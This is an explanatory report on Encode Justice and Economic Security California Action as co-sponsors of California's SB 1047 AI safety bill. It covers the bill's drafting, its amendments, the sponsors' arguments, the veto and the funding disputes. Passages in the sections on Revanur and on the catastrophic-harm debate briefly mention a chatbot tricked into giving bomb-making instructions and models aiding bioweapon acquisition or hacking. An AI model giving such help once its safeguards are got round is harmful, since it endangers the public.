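# Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as co-sponsors of SB 1047

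## The two groups and how the bill was put together (2020 to April 2024)

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that build them to test them for catastrophic dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, and to take precautions against those dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three outside organisations sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), the lobbying affiliate of an AI safety research organisation.

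### What a sponsor is in California

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in the United States Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. California calls that legislator the author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, "private individual, or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage". A sponsor in this sense is not a funder. People inside the process still mix up the terms. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode Justice, has called Wiener, the bill's author, "our bill sponsor".

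She did so in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, while explaining how much access co-sponsors get. She said that Encode Justice's people, as co-sponsors of SB 1047, were present for many of the negotiations, and that outside organisations rarely get that access in other states. She also said that many of the decisions were ultimately Wiener's.

Reporters have long been suspicious of the arrangement. Micheli (2019) summarised their complaint: legislators and their staff do not fully understand the bills that sponsors hand them. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that some bill authors defer heavily to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to agree with the approach himself. Calvin was working for a sponsor and had an incentive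 to credit the senator. Revanur gave a consistent account two years later.

### Encode Justice

Encode Justice grew out of Revanur's concern about the use of algorithms in bail decisions. The daughter of two software engineers, she grew up in San Jose and as a teenager read a ProPublica investigation into an algorithm that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published in January 2024, she told Drollette that the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones. Before reading the investigation, she had thought of algorithms as objective.

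In 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a three-tier risk assessment. Local News Matters, in *Replacing cash bail* (2020), reported that opponents thought it would transfer judges' authority to an algorithm. Revanur, then 15, gathered 20 or 30 students, mostly from her own and neighbouring schools, to campaign against the measure. They ran phone banks, wrote explanatory material and worked with community organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. The measure lost by about 13 points. It is hard to know how much the students contributed to its defeat, since bail-bond firms, whose business it would have abolished, also campaigned against it.

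Accounts of the founding date differ slightly. Revanur told The Williams Record, in *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, that the victory moved the students to become an organisation, but Encode, as the group now calls itself, gives July 2020, months before the vote. Both accounts fit her interview with Drollette, according to which a single-issue campaign started that summer and became a formal organisation after the election. The group's reach is also a little uncertain. The Williams Record reported 600 students in 40 countries around 2023, and Drollette reported 900 in 30 countries a few months later.

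The group's agenda widened to include facial recognition, surveillance, disinformation and job losses. In 2022 Revanur advised the White House science office on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles, and Encode Justice lobbied senators when the project stalled. This work had little to do with the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed.

Revanur's views changed between late 2022 and the start of 2024. She told 80,000 Hours that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that AI would not be good enough, and that people would hand decisions to biased or unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Friends who knew of her advocacy tried and failed to persuade her to worry about far more capable systems. The release of ChatGPT in her first year at college changed her mind. Using language models every day, she felt "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had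 been. She now has nearly the opposite fear, that society underestimates what AI will be able to do.

That is a recollection from 2026, but the older interviews broadly support it. She talked to The Williams Record mostly about bias, privacy, social media and work, though she also described a "growing tension" between present and longer-term risks. In January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, she told Drollette about a chatbot that users had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions and about drug-discovery software that had produced designs for lethal chemicals. She said that humanity might lose meaningful control of AI, and that Encode Justice was shifting towards such threats without dropping the older ones. The group's account of its origins has also changed since then. *Sneha Revanur*, Encode's current biography of her, traces the founding to her realising that strategic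 advocacy would matter as AI grew in importance. She does say that she already believed in 2020 that politicians were paying AI too little attention, so the newer version is not an invention, but it leaves out bail, the cause that brought in the first members.

Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, led its co-sponsorship of SB 1047, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. He was still an undergraduate, described on Encode Justice's staff page as a senior in computer science at Indiana University who had worked in technical AI roles at Deloitte and NASA. CalMatters records that he testified on the bill on 23 April and 2 July 2024. Revanur also testified before the State Senate in April, according to her post, which American Kahani reproduced in *AI With a Cause*.

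### Economic Security California Action

The second group, Economic Security California Action, came to AI from economic policy. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, created its national parent, the Economic Security Project, with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren. The project started in 2016, when more than 100 entrepreneurs, activists, researchers and philanthropists signed on to promote direct cash payments. It spent its first years on guaranteed income, meaning regular payments without conditions. In 2017 the project and Michael Tubbs, the mayor of Stockton, California, announced a pilot there, which began paying out in 2019.

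The Economic Security Project also began working on monopoly in 2019, when Hughes publicly called for the break-up of Facebook. A $10 million Antimonopoly Fund followed, which the group describes as a way to bring the issue of corporate power into the mainstream. Its advocacy affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, says it thinks it can win two fights, one for guaranteed income and one against monopolies.

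Economic Security California Action, which Teri Olle led in 2024, is the Californian affiliate of that organisation. The documents use different names for this sponsor. Wiener's office shortened the name to "Economic Security California", while the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis used the full name in its text and "Economic Security Project Action" in its list of supporters.

### The CAIS Action Fund and effective altruism

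The third sponsor, the CAIS Action Fund, was the specialist in AI safety. It is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research on large-scale risks from AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded the Center. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

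Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Part of the movement prioritizes the risk that AI destroys humanity. Opponents of SB 1047 later claimed that effective altruists were behind the bill, which makes people's ties to the movement relevant here. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed both Revanur and Calvin, grew out of effective altruism.

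### From San Francisco conversations to a bill

According to Micheli, a sponsored bill usually starts when a group brings an idea or finished language to a legislator, who then carries the bill. With SB 1047, the senator had the idea first.

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener became interested by talking with people in San Francisco, where the risks of AI were a common topic at social gatherings. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, gives a similar history on Astral Codex Ten. He cites a New York Times report that Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Alexander adds that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener at someone's request. He knew that part personally, but the rest of his account comes from anonymous people on the bill's side and deserves caution.

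In September 2023 Wiener put forward SB 294, an intent bill, which states what its author wants a law to achieve and leaves the operative rules for later. He then looked for organisations that could help him write those rules. According to Calvin, this led him to contact the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, and the three worked on putting "additional technical meat on the bones". So the sponsors did much to shape the bill's details, but they did not originate the project. Calvin did not say which group worked on which clause, and no public drafting record shows this.

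At the launch, Senator Scott Wiener's office published a statement from each group in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, and these give some idea of the groups' interests. Revanur talked about guardrails to protect her generation and later ones, and was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill". Calvin mentioned both the most severe risks and access for academics and startups. Olle talked about a market controlled by a few corporations, without mentioning catastrophe. As a remedy, she welcomed CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which researchers, startups and community groups could develop AI.

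Her group's press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (Economic Security California Action, 2024), went further in the same direction. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought SB 1047 was about public computing. The release mentioned safety testing in a sentence near the top and again in a short paragraph further down, which also mentioned fair pricing.

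On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits the economic group with coming up with CalCompute and calls the group a "generic progressive nonprofit" outside his own circle. He supposes that somebody made a deal to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety advocates, but he qualifies this with "apparently" and names no one who was present. The press release is consistent with his account but does not prove it, since Olle praised Wiener in it for leading the effort and did not claim the idea for her group. Such a deal would explain why the bill contains both rules against mass-casualty weapons and rules on the price of cloud computing.

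### The bill in March 2024

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April, was the first full public analysis of the bill. It covers the 20 March version, which later amendments changed a good deal.

The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's executive order on AI. Wiener put the largest models of the time at about 10^25, a tenth of that, so the bill covered no existing model. Training a model of the covered size would cost more than $100 million. Because training methods grow more efficient, the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that size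 is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be malicious. The committee's staff questioned who would decide which benchmarks were common.

Developers had to look for "hazardous capabilities". These were abilities that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million or more
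- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal in a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably ruling out that the model had such a capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that made this determination certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

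The industry coalition argued that this requirement was circular, because a developer has to train a model in order to test it but could not train it without first declaring it safe. The committee's staff answered that the opponents had misread the text, which required developers only to determine *whether* they could make the finding. The staff expected that most could not. The bill allowed those developers to train the model if they first protected it against theft and misuse, wrote a safety and security protocol with testing procedures, and built in the means to shut down every copy, which the analysis called a "kill switch". After training, they had to test the model again, and they could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. If they knew of such a risk in advance, they could not train the model at all. Developers had to report safety incidents to the new office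 within 72 hours.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction, damages for people harmed, or the full shutdown or deletion of the model. Those remedies required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

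The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off those customers' computing power in an emergency. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that minimum capacity, running at full speed, would take eleven or twelve days to complete a training run at the threshold.

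The bill's economic provisions required cloud providers and developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Cloud providers could still give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. Economic Security California Action defended these provisions in particular in its letter to the committee, citing the hold that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had on cloud computing and large models. Encode Justice's letter dealt with testing, cybersecurity and monitoring.

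CalCompute was the least developed part of the bill. The Department of Technology was to commission consultants, including people from national laboratories and public universities, to study the existing cloud market, estimate costs and propose a way of choosing which projects could use the machines. The money could come from the state budget, local funds, grants or private donations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned that the most likely donors were the companies the bill was meant to regulate, and the committee's staff suggested stronger safeguards against industry capture. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, commended CalCompute, although it opposed the bill and dismissed the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent as "speculative fiction".

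## The case the sponsors made in public (February to September 2024)

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action argued for SB 1047 on different grounds, but both repeatedly called its requirements common sense. They meant that large AI companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and that it would hardly affect small companies. Opponents disputed both points. Wiener amended the bill so heavily that some claims on each side applied to one version but not another.

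### Promises the companies had already made

In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee for the April hearing, Encode Justice wrote that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies". The committee's staff partly agreed, and quoted promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made to the White House in July 2023. The companies had promised to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The quoted promises did not include a shutdown mechanism or any penalty for failure, so "already in use" was a fair description of the bill's testing and security rules, but less so of the bill as a whole.

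In August, Sunny Gandhi wrote in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, a guest column for CalMatters, that Google and Meta had made "grand promises about AI safety" and were now lobbying against a bill that would hold them to those promises. Sneha Revanur and Jason Winston George, an actor on the national board of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, made the same accusation in a September article on Encode's website. The companies explained their opposition differently. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to rules on how they develop models rather than rules on the harm people do with them. A company can test its models for safety in good faith and still not want a state attorney general to judge whether the tests were good enough.

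Revanur and George summarized the bill as four provisions: testing, safeguards, accountability and transparency. They compared it to car safety. Electric car batteries can explode, they said, so manufacturers tested the first ones extensively, and nobody would accept a fast car without seatbelts. The comparison works well for defects in the product but less well for misuse, which much of the bill addressed, because a carmaker is not normally held responsible for a driver who uses the car as a weapon. Car safety tests are also well established, whereas Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the science behind AI safety tests "underdeveloped".

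### Whether the bill covered only giants

Encode Justice told the committee that the bill "doesn't burden smaller AI startups" or academics, because a covered model would cost at least $100 million to develop. The March text contained no such figure. It defined covered models by computing power or comparable performance, so it could have reached much smaller companies if training became cheaper. Wiener's defence was more careful, because he said that such models were "today" costing more than $100 million.

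Later versions of the bill added training cost to the definition of a covered model. By September, according to Kohler, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train and also pass a computing threshold. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, took over responsibility for the result.

Gandhi overstated the point when he wrote in his column that the bill applied only to companies "spending hundreds of millions". A company that spent $10 million modifying somebody else's very large model could also have come under it. That is still far more than most startups and university laboratories could spend, so his assurance was correct for them as far as direct duties went.

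The remaining dispute was about indirect effects and borderline cases of the definition. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and was reportedly developing an AI startup, argued that nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Wiener pointed to an amendment that limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The duty would not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running. This addresses much of Li's objection for open models, but not for companies that rent access to a closed one.

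A coalition of eight business and policy groups objected to the cost threshold itself in a letter of 27 August, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The bill calculated training costs from average market prices for cloud computing. The coalition thought this average would be nearly impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices. That would have been a problem for a company spending close to $100 million on training, but hardly for one spending $5 million.

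### The August amendments

The Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what changed from the July version.

| Subject | July version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury, sent to the Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, sent to the Attorney General |
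| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division under a new board | The board alone, which approves regulations that the Government Operations Agency writes |
| When a developer may not release a model | Unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Who can sue | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |
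| CalCompute | Consultants to create a public cluster | A consortium to write a framework for one, if the legislature provides money |

Kohler adds that developers now had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required in an earlier draft. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases. A court asks whether the developer acted as a sensible developer would have, and a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence.

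Some supporters of regulation thought this had ruined the bill. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who founded the AI safeguards nonprofit Transparency Coalition, wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Their main objection was that the Attorney General could now sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an oil driller accountable only after the spill.

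Eleveld and Jaisimha had a point, but they exaggerated it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that the bill as passed also let the Attorney General act on imminent threats to public safety. The restriction wasn't entirely new either, because the March text had already limited the state's remedies to actual harm or an imminent risk. They also left out the audits, which the amendments moved two years earlier.

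Much of the bill's accountability remained. Developers had to publish a redacted safety protocol, give the Attorney General the full protocol and the auditor's report on request, and report safety incidents. The bill still protected employees who reported violations. The Attorney General could seek damages and injunctions, and civil penalties in narrower circumstances. The more serious loss was expertise. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications every year. Without it, the Attorney General's office would have had to rely on outside auditors and its own lawyers to tell a good safety protocol from a poor one. In the spring, the Senate committee's staff had recommended strengthening the division and considering mandatory audits, but the final bill included only the audits.

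The business coalition acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix its basic fault of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

### The House Democrats and Gandhi's reply

On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it. This was awkward for the sponsors because the opposition came from prominent members of Wiener's own party and weakened the claim in Gandhi's column that "Big Tech" was drowning out ordinary Californians.

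Gandhi answered them the following week in *Setting the Record Straight*. He found it "frankly surprising" that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was acting, and told them that if they disliked state rules, they could pass a federal law to override them. He then addressed their objections one by one.

On the state of testing, Gandhi replied that society does not normally wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that the bill required only reasonable care. He also said the House members were wrong to write that developers would have to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet issued. According to Gandhi, the bill contained no such requirement, and NIST had issued relevant guidance in July. The House members' objection would have been sound in the spring, however,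 because the March text required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from NIST.

The House members had also written that developers could not "completely control what end users do", and that certifying outcomes might endanger users' privacy. A standard of reasonable care partly answers the complaint about control, since it does not require complete control. Gandhi did not respond to the privacy concern.

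He gave more detail on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He pointed to the $10 million rule on fine-tuning and the limit on the shutdown duty, which both helped open-source developers. But developers still had to judge before release whether there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they cannot take back a model once they have published it.

The House members saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Gandhi had a strong answer to the first concern, which was that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving the headquarters would not avoid it. His answer to the second was weaker. He argued that companies would be foolish to leave the world's fifth-largest economy when compliance was cheap, and quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected reasonable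 regulation to reinforce the region's advantage. Revanur and George later cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had dismissed the threats to leave as "theater" and "bluster". Amodei is a better witness on this point than either sponsor because his company would have been subject to the bill.

The last objection was about priorities. Lofgren wanted legislators to deal with "demonstrable risks" such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 addressed none of them and called for "a 'both/and' approach", noting that Encode Justice also worked on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and AI in warfare. This approach was consistent with the group's history. Wiener replied similarly that other bills dealt with many of those problems.

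Gandhi also denied that catastrophic harms were purely hypothetical. He wrote that AI systems had already given "practical assistance" with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking ability. In September Revanur and George added that OpenAI had rated its newest system a "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its predecessor. The business coalition said that there was no real-world case of anyone using such a model to cause mass casualties. Both sides could be right, because models could have dangerous abilities that no one had yet used to cause a disaster. The coalition also cited research that language models could not acquire new skills independently and so posed no existential threat, but this has little bearing on whether a model could help a terrorist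 who asked.

### Market power and CalCompute

Economic Security California Action's distinctive argument was about competition. In its committee letter, the group argued that the three dominant companies also owned businesses that supplied or used their cloud computing and models, so they could favour some competitors over others through prices and private deals. It wanted the bill's pricing rules to stop this. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would instead protect the incumbents, because it treated existing large models and their derivatives more favourably than new ones.

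Olle's public statements on the votes and the veto discuss corporate power in general and CalCompute, but not the price rules. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) quoted her as welcoming "common-sense regulation" and a "state-of-the-art" computing infrastructure for researchers and startups without hundreds of millions to invest. On 28 August, in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she said the bill "democratizes access to AI development through CalCompute".

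By then the bill no longer created a public cloud computing cluster. The amended version set up a consortium that would report to the legislature by 1 January 2026 on how such a cluster might work, and even that depended on money in a future budget. The day before Olle's statement, the business coalition had complained that CalCompute was now "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist. The coalition had its own reasons for pointing this out, but its description was closer to the text than Olle's. Gandhi had made the same mistake as Olle when he told the House Democrats in his reply that the bill "creates a public cloud computing cluster".

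The claim appeared again on 26 September in *Newsom’s Next Bold Move* (2024), an article that Economic Security California Action posted among its media coverage without naming an author or an outlet. The article mostly appealed to Newsom's ambition. It said he had issued marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2004, before public opinion supported it, and suggested that AI could be his next such cause. It called the bill's "commonsense guardrails" a lower bar than the rules for a new car or a children's toy. It also answered the argument that regulation would help China by arguing that American companies compete with Chinese ones in dozens of regulated industries, and that nobody proposes to abolish worker safety rules for that reason.

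### The polls

Both groups said the public was on their side. In his column, Gandhi wrote that 66 percent of voters did not trust technology companies to put AI safety first on their own, that nearly nine in ten thought it important for California to develop safety rules, and that 82 percent supported "the core provisions captured in SB 1047". He did not say who conducted the polling, how many people answered or what the questions were.

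In his reply to the House Democrats, he said that 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill itself. *Newsom's Next Bold Move* said that 77 percent of California voters wanted companies to test powerful AI systems before deployment. If both were citing the same survey, they described its finding differently. A voter might want safety tests but dislike the audits, the shutdown rule or the Attorney General's powers, or might favour testing without ever having heard of SB 1047.

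The article also claimed that 80 percent of voters nationally wanted Newsom to sign. This figure at least concerned the bill, though most of those voters lived outside California. After the veto the sponsors went further and listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind SB 1047, alongside unions and named researchers. The figures make it plausible that testing AI was popular, but they are poor evidence of how many Californians had considered this bill and wanted it.

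### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 members in favour and 16 against, but Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the bill history. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, although the amendments had mostly softened the bill.

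Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in national security risks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

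Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and size. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

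Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for covering only the largest models, a limit the sponsors had spent months citing to reassure people. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made the same criticism as Newsom in March. Extending the bill to small models would have answered this objection but imposed duties on the startups that the sponsors had promised to spare. The bill partly met his demand that regulation keep pace with the technology, since it required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year.

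The sponsors replied the same day in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be changed. Olle blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Google, Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but the veto message cannot show how much their lobbying influenced Newsom. Gandhi said that the bill had energised young leaders across the country and that Encode Justice would continue to push for AI safety rules.

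## The claim that effective altruists were behind the bill (2024)

Some opponents of SB 1047 objected to the people behind the bill as well as to its text. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported an early example for Fortune in July. Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" after seeing a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), which included groups that received money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

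Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued at length that effective altruists were behind the bill. His article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, appeared in August in Pirate Wires, a technology publication. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA causes, and had drafted the bill "in all but name". (Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.) Ball also wrote that almost every relevant party outside the movement opposed the bill. His article mentions neither Encode Justice nor Economic Security California Action.

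From the New World, a newsletter, also complained of "Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at CAIS. A later attack, Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, did name Encode. It argued that Encode takes money from the Future of Life Institute, which in turn takes money from donors associated with Moskovitz. By November 2025, the accusation was no longer limited to particular bills. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody seems to have accused Economic Security California Action by name.

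The accusation combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Critics claimed that EA money funded CAIS and that CAIS shaped the bill's text. They also implied that the whole sponsoring coalition belonged to the movement, that hardly anyone else wanted the bill, and that the bill was bad for these reasons.

### CAIS's money and its hand in the text

Ball was roughly right about the money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*, a grant record, lists $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists another $4,025,729 in April 2023. Ball probably had the total of these two grants, $9.2 million, in mind. There were at least two more. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*, an entry in a grants database, lists $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, and Good Ventures dates a final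 grant of $1,866,559 to October 2023. Altogether, CAIS received about $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Open Philanthropy described the last payment as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. The funder was therefore already withdrawing when Wiener introduced the bill, though its money probably helped keep CAIS running through much of the campaign. The grants went to the research organisation, not to the CAIS Action Fund, which did the lobbying.

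Tallinn paid for the lobbying arm more directly. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of outside evaluators recommend how to divide his money. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,621,000 for the CAIS Action Fund and $1,146,000 for CAIS itself. The round took place in the second half of 2024, so some of the money may have arrived after the veto, but the fund had paid $1,120,000 of the Action Fund's share before the round ended. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten sat on the panel that recommended most of the Action Fund's money, which is another reason to treat him as a participant.

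It is harder to establish how much of the text came from CAIS, because no public record shows which sponsor wrote what. Ball quotes Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund as saying that the fund was created after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help with policy. This supports Ball's view that Wiener relied on CAIS, but the project began with Wiener.

Many other people then changed the text. In August Calvin went through the amendments on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, which also included Ball. He said that staff of the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees had worked on the bill, and that Wiener's office and the sponsors had adopted "a good fraction" of the changes Anthropic asked for. The rules for auditors came from the privacy committee, and the appropriations committee developed them further. Calvin had a reason to play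 down his employer's part, but successive versions of the bill show that its content changed substantially.

Ball's own account gives some evidence that CAIS did not get everything it wanted. He writes that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. The threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26, a thousand times higher. If CAIS had written the bill alone, it would presumably have chosen a threshold closer to its own proposal.

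One of the amendments, however, supports Ball's case. Calvin said that the legislature had removed the pricing rules that Economic Security California Action had defended in the spring. CalCompute had also been reduced to a plan for a possible computing cluster, so the final bill dealt almost entirely with safety, which was CAIS's area of expertise. CAIS was probably the most influential outside group on the safety provisions, but "drafting it in all but name" goes beyond the evidence, especially for the August version.

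Ball also traced Wiener's connection with EA to housing. Wiener is a prominent supporter of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more building. According to Ball, Open Philanthropy had given the movement about $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time it sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. These grants make it likely that Wiener knew people in EA before he took up AI, but they are weak evidence that he got his opinions from them. He and the funder could have wanted more housing for their own reasons, and the money went to a housing group.

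### Money at Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action

Encode Justice did receive money from funders concerned with catastrophic AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), posted in February of that year, lists a $250,000 grant for general support. The institute's *2024 Grants* includes it among that year's awards but doesn't give a month, so the grant may have come before or after the veto. The institute had supported SB 1047 since the spring of 2024.

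Tallinn's funding was much smaller in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $50,000 for Encode Justice, about a thirtieth of what it recommended for the CAIS Action Fund, and the panel Alexander sat on recommended nothing. A year later the fund recommended ten times as much, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Funder and year of grant | CAIS and its Action Fund | Encode Justice |
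|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, to October 2023 | about $12.5 million | none found |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | none found | $250,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $2,767,000 | $50,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $1,061,000 | $516,000 |

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also lists CAIS, without an amount, but not Encode Justice. The institute publishes only some of its grants, so Encode Justice's absence does not rule out a grant.

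Encode names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. Others include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. The list does not include Open Philanthropy or the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy that funds work on technology. Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. It gives no amounts, so it is impossible to say what share of its 2024 budget came from people worried about extinction.

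Whether this makes Encode Justice an EA group depends on what counts as one. Tallinn's fund is close to the movement, and in 2025 it also recommended $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Revanur had come to share the movement's concern about very capable AI before the bill began, and Calvin later moved from the CAIS Action Fund to Encode. But Encode Justice had campaigned on algorithms since 2020, and the largest grant from Tallinn's fund came after the veto, so it can't explain why the group sponsored SB 1047. The campaign may well have brought Encode Justice to the funders' attention. Dossier's argument is even weaker, since any Moskovitz money would have reached Encode only through another organisation that makes its own decisions.

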